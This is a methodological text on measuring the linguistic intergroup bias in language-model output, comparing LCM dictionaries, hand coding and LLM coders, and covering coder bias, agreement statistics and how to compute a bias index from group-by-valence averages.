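*Beukeboom* distinguishes specificity from concreteness. "Rottweiler" is more specific than "animal" because it names a narrower category, while "a furry dog" is more concrete than "friendly animal" because it is easier to see and touch. Sommerauer and colleagues measured the specificity of nouns with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. They counted the broader categories above each noun, relative to a maximum depth of 20, and treated nouns with more categories above them as more specific.

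Adjectives don't form such a hierarchy, so the researchers counted the synonyms, antonyms, similar words and meanings that WordNet lists for each one. An adjective with fewer of these counts as more specific. They scored both word types from 1 (very general) to 5 (very specific) and averaged the scores over the text. They left out verbs because WordNet's verb hierarchy is mostly flat.

This omission matters for the LIB because the important difference between "he helped a neighbor" and "he is helpful to a neighbor" is the change from a verb to an adjective. A specificity score ignores "helped," so it rates the first sentence on "neighbor" alone and the second on "neighbor" and "helpful." Any difference between the two scores depends on how many related words WordNet has for "helpful," which is unrelated to whether the sentence describes an act or a trait.

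Specificity can also vary while the kind of description stays the same. "He is a burglar" is more specific than "he is a criminal," but both put the man in a category, and the LCM would score them the same.

Still, the concepts overlap. Beukeboom points out that as a description moves from "hits" to "fights" to "is aggressive," each term covers a wider range of behavior and is harder to observe. Specificity and concreteness therefore both fall. State verbs fit this pattern less well, since "he hates B" is harder to observe than "he hits B" but isn't a broader category of the same act. Sommerauer and colleagues argue that the LCM itself mixes the two properties, so they keep them apart. This is a good argument for reporting concreteness and specificity as separate results, but not for substituting either one for an abstraction score in a test of the LIB.

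### Why a measure may fail on other texts

A program that matches human judgment on one kind of writing may fail on another. Yeomans compared nine measures of concreteness on texts from 9,780 people, including feedback for colleagues, tips for a game, descriptions of a working day and plans for an online course. Each set of texts had an independent benchmark, usually people's ratings of how specific or actionable a text was, but sometimes the instruction the writers had received, such as to explain either how or why they did their work.

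The table shows how four of the measures correlate with the benchmark after adjusting for text length. A positive number means that a measure correctly identified concrete texts.

| Measure | Descriptions | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| LCM Dictionary with tagged adjectives and nouns | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Syntax-LCM | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Brysbaert ratings | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Verbal immediacy | 0.36 | −0.12 |

Both LCM programs worked somewhat on descriptions but not at all on advice. Verbal immediacy, which combines features such as "I" and the present tense, was the best of the nine measures on descriptions, but on advice its scores ran opposite to the expected direction. The Brysbaert ratings were weak everywhere but consistent. They did better on course plans, where they correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings of how specific a plan was.

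Even the good results are modest, since a correlation of 0.26 means that the LCM Dictionary accounted for about 7% of the variation in the benchmark. The two LCM programs also agreed poorly with each other, with an average correlation of 0.35. An auditor who tried both and reported whichever result showed a bias would be more likely to report a false one. Yeomans cites a simulation in which being able to choose between two correlated measures roughly doubled the rate of false positives, so the auditor should name the main measure before seeing any results.

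Collins and Boyd defend the LCM programs by arguing that Yeomans's benchmarks weren't based on the LCM. People who rated whether advice was specific or actionable weren't judging what the LCM measures, so there was no reason to expect a strong correlation. Collins and Boyd also see the better results on descriptions as a good sign, because researchers developed the LCM for descriptions of behavior and study linguistic bias in such texts.

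The objection is fair, but it also weakens the good results. The texts Yeomans classed as descriptions were accounts of people's own workdays, reactions to upsetting words and definitions of emotions, and none described how someone else behaved. The set closest to an audit, which he classed as advice, had teachers writing to parents about their children, and he reports that the LCM did best there. His comparison therefore gives some reason to expect these programs to work on descriptions of people, but it doesn't measure how accurate they would be.

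Yeomans also looked at each word type separately. In the descriptions, the word types ranked roughly in the order the LCM predicts. In the advice, no published set of weights fit the results, with or without nouns. Changing the weights is therefore unlikely to make the formula work on texts it doesn't suit.

Training a new model for each kind of text worked better in most cases. Yeomans trained simple models on short word sequences and word ratings, then tested them on new texts. Scores from the model trained on the specificity of course plans correlated at 0.73 with the ratings of other plans, but at −0.03 with the benchmark for descriptions. A model trained on advice did worse on descriptions, at −0.11. An auditor can compare how a language model describes two groups in reference letters, but a score of 2.8 in a letter may not mean the same as 2.8 in a news item.

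Text length can also confound comparisons of abstraction. In the advice, word count predicted concreteness better than any of the nine measures did, with a correlation of 0.54, but in the descriptions it did not predict concreteness. If a model writes longer texts about one group, the auditor should check whether the difference in abstraction remains among texts of similar length.

### What word counts miss

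All the LCM programs assume that a word's type shows how far a sentence generalizes. Beukeboom objects that people can use the same type of word to do quite different things. His examples with "run" and "help" show the problem:

| Sentence | Value of the verb | What the sentence describes |
|---|---|---|
| "He runs to his work" | 1 | An act that people can observe |
| "In his mind, he runs through all the options" | 1 | A mental state |
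| "He is a person who runs from responsibility" | 1 | A character trait |
| "The girl helped her mother yesterday" | 2 | One occasion |
| "The girl always helped her mother" | 2 | A lasting pattern |

"Runs to his work" and "runs from responsibility" contain the same verb, so they get the same value from a verb list. But the second is an accusation about the man's character, as abstract in effect as "he is irresponsible." In the sentences about the girl, the verb stays the same and the adverb "always" makes the statement general, but the formula leaves it out because it includes only verbs, adjectives and nouns.

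A verb may also only help identify a person. In another of Beukeboom's examples, the speaker mentions that "the guy who runs to work" was at a party. A program would still count "runs" as though the speaker were reporting his behavior.

These cases could hide a strong bias. Suppose a language model writes that the Alder tenant "paid the rent late in March" and that the Birch tenant "always pays the rent late." The second description generalizes as much as "unpunctual" does, but both sentences use the same verb. If nouns are not scored, the sentences get identical scores and the audit detects no bias.

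Generic statements pose a similar problem. "Boys play with trucks" has an action verb and no adjective, so the formula puts it near the concrete end of the scale. Yet it is a claim about boys in general, and a single boy who ignores trucks doesn't refute it. The LCM scores only how behavior is described, so the score doesn't reflect whether the subject is one boy or boys in general.

Human coders who strictly follow word types would make the same mistakes as computer programs. Beukeboom sees little harm in this when researchers write the sentences themselves, because they can make sure that the action verb describes a single act. The problem arises when people or language models choose their own words. In that case, he recommends that coders read each description in context and decide whether it refers to an observable act, a class of behaviors, a mental state or a trait. He also recommends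 recording whether it is about an individual, a subgroup or a whole category.

The result would still be a four-step scale that an auditor could average in the same way, but each score would depend on the meaning of the sentence. "Runs from responsibility" would score 4. "Always helped her mother" would score higher than the 2 it gets for its verb. The coding rules would determine how much higher, and the auditor should settle them before coding starts.

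Nobody seems to have measured how often language models generalize in this way. It may be common in reference letters, where phrases such as "consistently delivers" and "never fails to help" are conventional. Researchers can check for it by counting terms such as "always," "often," "never" and "tends to" for each group. If these terms are more frequent for one group, a word-type score probably misses part of the difference in how the model describes the groups.

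### Which measure for which text

The right measure depends mostly on how freely the model writes and on how many texts there are.

| Texts | Main measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred short descriptions | Hand coding in context | Agreement between two coders |
| Thousands of short retellings of fixed acts | LCM verb list plus adjectives about the person, without ordinary nouns | Agreement with a hand-coded sample |
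| Letters, summaries and news items | Coding of each statement in context | Generic statements and words such as "always" |
| Advice or plans | Brysbaert ratings, as a weak measure of concreteness only | No use as a test of the LIB |

For letters and other long texts, the auditor can hand-code a sample, then either train a program on it or have a language model do the coding, provided that the results match the human codes. Yeomans found that about 200 labeled texts were enough for a simple trained program to beat many ready-made measures, and that accuracy improved little beyond about 500. His programs predicted concreteness ratings, so a program that predicts LCM codes might need more labeled texts.

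In the design for northern and southern Italians, the auditor could start with the 144 pilot texts. Two coders would score them by hand, and the auditor would compare their scores with those from the verb list. If the hand scores and verb-list scores differ mainly on texts with "always" or "tends to," a rule for those words may be enough. If they differ throughout, the verb list isn't suitable as the main measure. The Syntax-LCM can serve as a second measure, but the auditor should report its results even if they contradict the main measure's.

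The auditor has to compare the program's scores with hand coding separately for each group. A program might correlate well with the coders overall and still score the texts about southerners 0.2 points too high. The auditor also needs to know whether the program gets the bias index right, which is harder than scoring abstraction alone because the program must also sort good behavior from bad.

For other languages, the auditor needs a separate verb list. One exists for Polish, and *Analysis of Autistic Adolescents' Essays Using Computer Techniques* used it as an alternative to hand coding. Beukeboom advises developing and validating the coding rules and programs separately for each language. An auditor who translated an English list would need to check it against a hand-coded sample in the target language before relying on it.

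## Using a language model to code the descriptions

Language models can code thousands of descriptions at little cost, and they can use context as human coders do. A model can often classify "always pays the rent late" as a habit, which a word list can't do, and it can identify whom an adjective describes.

Recent models do well on some distinctions that depend on context. In *A large-scale, unsupervised pipeline for automatic corpus annotation using LLMs*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) used GPT-5 to sort 143,933 sentences containing the verb "consider." The verb expresses a judgment about someone in "They consider him intelligent," but means "think about" in "Please consider all options." A simple word search can't separate these uses. GPT-5 was right more than 98% of the time, and the task and a second round of coding together cost about $104.

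### Labels, descriptions and generic statements

The most relevant test of a language model as a coder builds on the social category and stereotype communication (SCSC) framework, which Camiel Beukeboom and Christian Burgers proposed in 2019. The framework separates how speakers label people from how they describe what those people do. Labels can generalize across people ("girls" rather than "this girl"), and descriptions can generalize across occasions ("is helpful" rather than "helped her mother yesterday").

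The framework links these choices to three things people believe about a group:

- **Entitativity** is how far they see the group as a single unit instead of a loose set of individuals.
- **Stereotype content** is what they expect its members to be like.
- **Essentialism** is how far they think those characteristics are fixed.

A plural noun such as "immigrants" makes a group seem more like a unit, while a concrete verb makes behavior seem less like a fixed trait.

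A generic statement such as "girls are sweet" generalizes in both ways at once. A singular sentence such as "A girl wears pink" can also be about girls in general. Beukeboom reviews experiments in which people learned about invented groups from generic statements. They became more likely to explain a member's behavior by the characteristic they had read about, to expect it in new members, and to assume that members were alike in other ways.

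An abstraction score misses generic statements, but a coder that records whom each statement is about can count them. It should count praise and criticism separately. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) examined which quantifier Mistral-7B implicitly attached to stereotypes that had none. It was mostly "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. If human readers do the same, they apply a negative generic statement to more of the group than a positive one with the same grammar.

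### How well five models applied the framework

Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, turned the framework into questions that a coder can answer about a sentence:

| Part of the sentence | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | Does the sentence label someone by race or gender? | Yes, no |
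| | Is the target specified? | Specified, generic |
| | What is the label's connotation? | Positive, neutral, negative |
| | What is its grammatical form? | Noun, other |
| | How much of the group does it cover? | Whole group, subset, individual |
| Behavior | What does the description report? | Situational behavior, enduring characteristic, other |
| | How does the speaker word it? | Abstract (state verbs, adjectives), concrete (action verbs) |
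| | Does the speaker explain it? | Yes, no |
| | Do any words signal how usual it is? | Typical ("always"), exceptional ("only this time"), none |

The coder also copies out the label and the description. Görge and colleagues left out irony and negation to keep the coding objective, so an auditor studying the negation bias has to count negations separately.

The scheme's most useful feature for an audit is that it separates what a description reports from how the speaker words it. Görge and colleagues coded "She read romance novels constantly" as an enduring characteristic described in concrete words, whereas coding with a verb list would capture only the concrete wording.

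They tested the scheme on 100 sentences from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentences that crowd workers wrote to express or contradict stereotypes. They chose only stereotypes about race or gender and skipped sentences that earlier critics had found faulty. Two people coded the sample separately and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96 overall and 0.93 for abstract versus concrete wording. The two coders then settled their differences, and the agreed codes were used to check the answers of five models.

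The prompt defined each question and included nine worked examples. Increasing the number of examples from one to six raised accuracy substantially, but adding the last three, which covered unusual cases, lowered it slightly. Splitting the task into one prompt for the label and another for the behavior had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B but made the smallest model much worse at coding behavior.

| Model | Label questions (average accuracy) | Behavior questions (average accuracy) | Abstract or concrete wording |
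|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 75% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 74% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76% | 59% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 57% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 56% | 56% |

Over all the questions, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 81% and GPT-4 averaged 83%. Both did worst on the question closest to the LCM, about abstract and concrete wording, and even the better model got it wrong in almost three sentences out of ten. According to Görge and colleagues, the models had trouble focusing on the verbs and adjectives alone. Both made a similar mistake with the connotation of labels, often giving the sentiment of the whole sentence instead.

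All five models are now old, and GPT-5's results on "consider" suggest that newer ones would do better. An auditor still has to check this, because distinguishing events from habits may be harder than distinguishing two meanings of a verb. People find it hard too. *Decomposing Generalization* (2019) reports that when people labeled types of clauses in ordinary text, their agreement had a kappa of 0.68 for generic clauses but only 0.43 for habitual ones. The near-perfect agreement on CrowS-Pairs may be partly due to its short sentences, which people wrote to express stereotypes.

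### The score learned from human rankings

Görge and colleagues also combined the codes into a single score for the strength of a stereotype. They took their target from an earlier study by Yang Liu, in which people repeatedly compared four sentences and ranked them by how strong a stereotype each expressed. A statistical procedure turned these rankings into a number for each sentence. Görge and colleagues then fitted a linear regression:

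> predicted score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + βₙAₙ

Each *A* is 1 if the sentence has a certain feature, such as a noun label, and 0 if it doesn't. Each *β* is the weight that best reproduces the human scores. The most influential feature was how much of the group the label covers, followed by the label's connotation and then by how far the description generalizes. Words such as "always" appeared to weaken a stereotype, which contradicts the framework. The sample contained few such words, so the researchers dropped that feature.

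The predicted scores differed from the human scores by 0.05 on average when people coded the features, and by 0.06 when Llama 3.3 70B coded them. On 483 new sentences, the average error was 0.07. Most of the scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so even a poor predictor can have a small average error. For the 26 example sentences that Görge and colleagues list with both scores, the formula's average error is 0.07, compared with 0.08 if every sentence were given the same average score.

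The formula also gives "Men get hungry when they work hard" and "Women don't know how to drive" the same score, 0.629, because they have the same linguistic features. People's rankings put them at 0.488 and 0.678. Ignoring content suits a study of wording, but the formula also ignores whether the behavior is desirable, so it can't produce a bias index. An auditor should use the codes and leave out the combined score.

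### A coding procedure

1. **Extract the statements.** The coder model lists every statement about the person or group, in the exact words of the text. The prompt used by Görge and colleagues allows one label per sentence and, if a sentence mentions both an event and a trait, keeps only the trait. It would lose the good deed in "He is rude, but he carried her bags."
2. **Mask the group.** A program replaces "Alder" and "Birch" with a placeholder such as "TOWN." It should leave the grammar alone, so that "people from TOWN are rude" is still visibly a generic statement.
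3. **Code each statement** for word type, what it reports, whom it covers and whether the behavior is desirable.
4. **Compare the codes with those of two people** on a held-out sample, meaning statements that nobody used to develop the prompt.
5. **Fix the prompt and the model version**, code everything, and check a fresh random sample from each group.

Morin and Marttinen Larsson likewise checked samples both before and after the main run. In step 3, the codes would look like this:

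| Statement | Word type | What it reports | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the rent late in March." | Interpretive action verb | Event | One person |
| "He always pays the rent late." | Interpretive action verb | Habit | One person |
| "He resents his landlord." | State verb | Mental state | One person |
| "He is unpunctual." | Adjective | Trait | One person |
| "People from TOWN pay late." | Interpretive action verb | Habit | Whole group |

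The word types give the usual abstraction score. The next column gives the share of statements that report a habit or a trait. This measure requires no weights and picks up habits such as "always pays." The last column gives the number of generic statements.

The instructions need a definition and an example for every code. *Structured Interpretation of Temporal Relations* (2018) has short definitions to start from. Its habitual category, for example, covers repeated events, such as someone's weekly trips to the gym. Borderline cases need explicit rules. The prompt by Görge and colleagues treats "a black girl" as a generic label, and one of its examples also treats a man who came to a park once as generic. In an audit where most texts begin with "a man from Birch," that rule would cause ordinary reports to be coded as generic statements, so a man who did one thing on one day should count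 as an individual.

The order of the questions can also affect a model's answers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models answer ten questions about hateful comments, then reversed the order. Four of the models were then significantly less likely to give high ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a step on the rating scale fell by almost half. An auditor should use one order throughout and code a sample with the questions reversed to see whether the results change.

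The coder model's probabilities are worth saving if they are available. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the probability of every label, rather than only the most likely label, can affect the precision of later estimates. The probabilities can also help in choosing statements for a person to read, such as one the model codes as 55% habit and 45% event.

### Agreement with human coders

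In the design for northern and southern Italians, the 144 pilot texts can supply examples for the prompt, so the held-out sample has to come from the other texts. Two people code the masked statements by hand and resolve any disagreements. The auditor then compares the model's codes with theirs.

Suppose the sample contains 200 statements, 100 about each town, and the codes compare like this:

| Human code | Model: event | Model: habit | Model: mental state | Model: trait | Total |
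|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | **72** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Habit | 8 | **22** | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Mental state | 2 | 0 | **16** | 2 | 20 |
| Trait | 2 | 4 | 2 | **52** | 60 |
| Total | 84 | 30 | 20 | 66 | 200 |

The model and the people agree on the 162 statements in bold, or 81%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the model assigned its codes at random but used each code equally often as here, the expected agreement would be:

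> (80 × 84 + 40 × 30 + 20 × 20 + 60 × 66) ÷ 200² = 0.307

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could be:

> κ = (0.81 − 0.307) ÷ (1 − 0.307) = 0.73

The model recognized only 22 of the 40 habits, so it is weakest on the distinction that justified using it, even though many researchers would accept a kappa of 0.73.

Kappa also doesn't show whether the errors favor one group. According to the human codes, 100 of the 200 statements report a habit or a trait. Suppose 50 of these are about each town. The model missed 12 of the 100 and wrongly added 8 others. If the errors are split evenly between the towns, it finds 48 for each. In the worst case, all 12 misses are about Alder and all 8 additions are about Birch, so it finds 38 for Alder and 58 for Birch. Kappa is 0.73 either way, but the worst case produces a 20-point gap between towns that the audited model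 described in the same way. If that gap appeared only for undesirable behavior, it would look like an LIB.

The auditor should therefore make a separate table for each combination of group and valence, which requires a larger sample. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts code 5–10% of the texts. In the LIB test with 1,440 texts, this would be 72 to 144 texts, or 18 to 36 per combination. That is enough to reveal only a large difference in errors.

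High agreement among several models doesn't replace these checks. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the nine models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, but they didn't use the steps of the answer scale in a consistent order.

### When the coder shares the bias

A coder model was trained on much the same kind of text as the model it is checking, so it might code "He didn't wait his turn" as an event when the man is from Alder and as a sign of his character when he is from Birch. The audit would then attribute the coder's bias to the audited model.

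Good evidence shows that group labels can affect a model's coding. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies and changed only the first name. When the name was associated with Black people, 18 of the 19 models were less likely to call the person self-disciplined, and the average drop across all 19 was 6 percentage points. Yet every model was more likely to call people hireable if they had Black- or Arab-associated names. A model can therefore appear fair to a group, or even appear to favor it, on one question and be biased on another.

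An error of that size could matter in an audit. Suppose a coder mislabels 6% of the single bad acts by people from Birch as traits but makes no such errors for Alder. If acts score 2 and traits score 4, Birch's average score for undesirable behavior rises by 0.12 and its bias index falls by 0.12, even if the audited model describes people from both towns in the same way.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found differences between groups when they compared the nine models' ratings of comments about 14 groups with a scale derived from human ratings. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model rated comments about the group as significantly more or less hateful than its general strictness would predict. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than predicted.

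These studies asked models to judge people or hostility, which leaves more room for bias than asking whether a word is an adjective. Görge and colleagues argue that restricting a model to linguistic features reduces this risk of bias, but they didn't test this, and it seems nobody else has. The risk is probably greatest for ambiguous statements. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), models agreed least with human annotators on texts that the annotators disagreed about, and the annotators' demographic group had much less effect on agreement. However, that study compared groups of annotators, not the groups that the texts describe.

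Masking is the main protection, since a coder can't favor a town it can't identify, but it works only if nothing else in the text reveals the town. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a check for financial texts, in which researchers mask a company's name and ask a model to guess it. An auditor can likewise ask a model to guess the town. With equal numbers of texts about two towns, the model should be right about half the time if the masking works. If it does much better, the texts may still contain place names, foods or other clues.

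Dialect is harder to mask. When Törnberg gave the models the same messages in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, the differences were far larger than with names. A model that writes as a southern Italian may use dialect, which would reveal the speaker's region to the coder even if the text no longer names it.

Label swaps measure how much the group labels would bias the coder without masking. The auditor puts the labels back and has the model code each text twice, once with the label Alder and once with Birch. Only the label differs, so any consistent difference in the codes comes from the coder. Coding some texts twice with the same label shows how much the codes vary by chance. The swaps should cover both good and bad behavior to show whether the label's effect depends on the kind of behavior. If the coder read everything about Birch as more abstract, the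 bias index would stay mostly unchanged.

The auditor can also repeat the coding with a model from another developer. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that models differ in their patterns of errors, so a result can depend on which model a researcher chose. If two coders find different gaps between the towns, at least one is wrong, but coders that agree may still share a bias, as Törnberg's models from nine organizations often did. Törnberg also warns that comparing a small sample with human codes is unlikely to expose this kind of bias, which is a strong reason to do the label swaps even when kappa is high.

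Human coders should see masked texts too. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people made larger errors predicting the other gender's judgments than their own gender's, especially when women predicted men's. The errors of GPT-OSS 120B varied less. The task was not coding abstraction, but the result is a reason not to assume that human codes are free of group bias.

### How coding errors affect the result

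Coding errors that depend on the group can create a false gap, or hide or reverse a real one. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring coding errors can bias later estimates even when more than 90% of the codes are correct.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. When a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, the error rate approached 70%.

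Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing which model and which of a handful of paraphrased prompts to use.

*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) reports much more optimistic results. On more than 1,000 yes-or-no coding tasks, the best models had a median accuracy of 85%. On 23 rating tasks, GPT-5 matched the human consensus better than individual people did on 13 and worse on only 3. The paper also found that the exact wording of the prompt hardly mattered. These results are compatible with the less optimistic ones, because two sets of codes can be very similar overall and a small difference between groups can still be significant with one set but not the other. The LIB may well be small, so the auditor should choose the model and prompt before seeing any comparison between groups.

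A human-coded sample can also help the auditor correct the estimate, by measuring how the model's codes differ from the human ones in the sample and adjusting the result for all the texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for this, including the R package dsl. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* describes a method that uses no human codes but requires at least three imperfect coders. It may not help if all the coders have the same bias against Birch.

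Baumann and colleagues found that correction brought false positives down to the expected rate but could raise the share of real effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. With just 100 human-coded texts and no model codes, false positives occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model codes without correction. For an audit of only a few hundred texts, having people code all of them may be simpler and safer.

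## From abstraction scores to an estimate of bias

The estimate of bias comes from comparing the average abstraction scores for the four combinations of group and valence. The scores of individual texts don't measure bias on their own, because people and models write abstractly for many reasons.

### From four averages to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Keep the statements about the person or group.** In "The pharmacy was busy and he was rude," only the second half counts.
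2. **Give each statement a valence.** If the auditor supplied the acts and people have rated them, each statement takes the valence of the act it describes.
3. **Average the scores in each cell.** Averaging over the tellings of each act first, and then over acts, gives every act the same weight.
4. **Compute each group's bias index** by subtracting the average for undesirable content from the average for desirable content.
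5. **Subtract one group's index from the other's.** The result is the size of the interaction.

Suppose that a model describes matched acts by people from Alder and Birch, with these averages:

| | Desirable | Undesirable | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Birch | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Alder minus Birch | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

The interaction is 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7, in Alder's favor, because the model describes Alder's good acts 0.3 points more abstractly than Birch's and Alder's bad acts 0.4 points more concretely (bottom row).

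Alder's index of 0.6 would not be enough on its own to show intergroup bias, because the model might use adjectives to praise everyone and verbs to report everyone's faults. Birch's index would then also be 0.6, and the interaction would be zero.

Now suppose that all four cells average 3.4, almost halfway from state verbs to adjectives. The text is abstract, and the model describes most of what anyone does in terms of mental states or traits. That may be a fault, but it isn't an LIB, since both indices and the interaction are zero. The interaction would also be zero if both Alder cells averaged 3.4 and both Birch cells averaged 2.4.

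Some researchers analyze a single cell. Prati, Policardo and colleagues (2024), in *How Positive and Negative Intergroup Contact May Shape the Communication of Discrimination*, had 192 White British adults describe recent encounters with Asian British people, and measured hostility to the outgroup by how abstract the negative terms were. People who reported more frequent negative contact used more abstract negative terms. This measure suits a study that compares writers. But in an audit that compares groups, a model that used more adjectives about Birch in general would look hostile to Birch, even if its praise of Birch was as abstract as its criticism.

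The auditor can separate an LIB from a fixed preference by having the model write as a member of each town in turn, which gives two interactions. Suppose the interaction in Alder's favor is 0.7 with the Alder persona and 0.3 with the Birch persona. The fixed preference for Alder is the average, 0.5. The LIB is half the difference, 0.2, because it adds 0.2 to Alder's advantage with the Alder persona and subtracts 0.2 with the Birch persona.

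Softened acts fit neither valence, because coding them as undesirable behavior would count a compliment as abstract criticism. It is better to exclude them from the main analysis and check whether including them changes the result.

### How well programs recover the index

Collins and Boyd made the first published attempt to automate this whole process. The texts they used came from an earlier experiment in which 80 people read what they thought was an extract from an anthropology textbook. It described 12 behaviors of one member of a fictional group, six desirable (friendly or hospitable) and six undesirable (intrusive or sexist). A favorable version described the desirable behaviors abstractly and the undesirable ones concretely, and an unfavorable version did the reverse. The readers then described the person and the events as they would to friends about to visit the country. After four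 exclusions, 76 texts remained.

Collins and Boyd scored these texts with eight pipelines, which combined two ways of splitting text into sentences, two sentiment tools and two abstraction measures. The sentiment tools were VADER and CoreNLP, a Stanford toolkit that takes a word's context into account. The abstraction measures were the LCM Dictionary, with nouns counted, and the Syntax-LCM. Each pipeline classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, ignored the neutral ones, and subtracted the average abstraction of the negative sentences from that of the positive ones.

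The resulting indices had correlations of 0.354 to 0.460 with the hand-coded index. Even the best of them accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the hand-coded index, although Collins and Boyd call them good approximations and consider them impressive for ready-made tools. With so few texts, the correlations are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.62 for the highest and from about 0.14 to 0.54 for the lowest, so the ranking of the pipelines could easily change with new texts.

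An audit depends more on whether a pipeline detects the interaction. In this experiment, the two versions of the extract stand in for the two groups. The table shows average abstraction under one way of splitting sentences (the other gave similar results). The index is the difference between the averages.

| Method | Favorable extract: desirable / undesirable | Index | Unfavorable extract: desirable / undesirable | Index | Difference between indices |
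|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding | 3.39 / 2.53 | 0.86 | 2.74 / 2.89 | −0.15 | 1.01 |
| VADER, LCM Dictionary | 3.53 / 1.06 | 2.47 | 2.90 / 1.24 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| VADER, Syntax-LCM | 2.19 / 0.63 | 1.56 | 1.84 / 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| CoreNLP, LCM Dictionary | 2.76 / 2.61 | 0.15 | 1.89 / 2.96 | −1.07 | 1.22 |
| CoreNLP, Syntax-LCM | 1.70 / 1.64 | 0.06 | 1.16 / 1.80 | −0.64 | 0.70 |

Hand coding showed a significant interaction (p = 0.020). Readers of the favorable extract described the good behavior more abstractly than the bad, while readers of the unfavorable extract showed no clear difference.

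All four VADER pipelines missed the interaction, with p-values from 0.092 to 0.148. They gave strongly positive indices whichever extract people had read. When Collins and Boyd compared the indices directly, one VADER pipeline reached p = 0.047, but that test was one-sided, which roughly halves the p-value.

All four CoreNLP pipelines found the interaction (p = 0.022 to 0.042), but the significant contrast was in the opposite condition from hand coding. They showed no clear difference among readers of the favorable extract and a large one among readers of the unfavorable extract. An auditor who relied on CoreNLP would correctly report that the two sets of texts differ but misidentify which set has the lopsided wording.

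Collins and Boyd recommend CoreNLP with the LCM Dictionary. Their results support using it to screen large sets of similar texts for a difference in the average index, since every pipeline got the direction of that difference right. They don't support using it to judge a single text, to decide whether one group's index is above or below zero, or to explain which part of the wording produced a difference. A null result from a VADER pipeline is weak evidence of fairness, because these pipelines missed a bias that human coders found.

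The test was also easy, because nearly every sentence was about the fictional group and the programs didn't need to find the relevant statements. Collins and Boyd didn't check how closely people had repeated the extract, so some of the bias in the texts may come from copied wording. They add that their method may pick up an LEB as well as an LIB.

Ignoring neutral sentences can also remove concrete descriptions of bad acts from an audit. "He went past them to the counter" contains no word of praise or blame, so a sentiment tool may classify it as neutral and the pipeline would drop it, while keeping "He is rude." The undesirable cell could then consist mostly of trait words even if the model usually described bad acts concretely. Taking the valence from the supplied act avoids this problem and replaces the step on which the eight pipelines differed most.

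### When a cell is empty

Some of the averages in the table are impossible if every text contained both desirable and undesirable content. The least abstract word type has a value of 1, so no average should fall below 1, but VADER with the Syntax-LCM gives 0.63 and 0.77 for undesirable content. If the desirable and undesirable content in a text each score between 1 and 5, the index can't exceed 4, but the highest hand-coded index was 4.30 and the LCM Dictionary pipelines reached 4.20.

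The likely explanation is that texts with no content of one valence got a score of 0 for it. This fits the possible range of −5 to +5 that Collins and Boyd give for the index, since the index can reach either end only if one half scores 0. If this inference from the published numbers is right, an average of 0.63 means that at least 37% of those texts had a zero.

Scoring an empty half as zero turns a difference in what a text mentions into an apparent difference in abstraction. Suppose that every statement a model writes, good or bad, about either town, scores 3.0. All its texts contain praise, but only 50% of the Alder texts and 80% of the Birch texts contain criticism:

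| | Desirable | Undesirable, with empty halves scored 0 | Index | Index with empty halves left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.0 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Birch | 3.0 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Interaction | | | 0.9 | 0 |

The auditor would report a large bias in abstraction where none exists. The model does criticize Birch more often, which is worth reporting, but a sentiment classifier could have detected that.

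The problem is especially serious for language models because they mostly praise. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found mildly positive sentiment in texts about many demographic groups, with averages for men and women in two models between 0.11 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that model personas used words such as "violence" and "corruption" less often in their answers than real people did, and words such as "harmony" more often. If a model wrote only praise, with an average abstraction of 3.0 for every group, zero-scoring would give each group an index of 3.0, which would look like extreme favoritism toward everyone.

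Longer texts may not solve this. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions of invented people became more positive as models added detail, and that words for hardship and negative experiences were largely absent.

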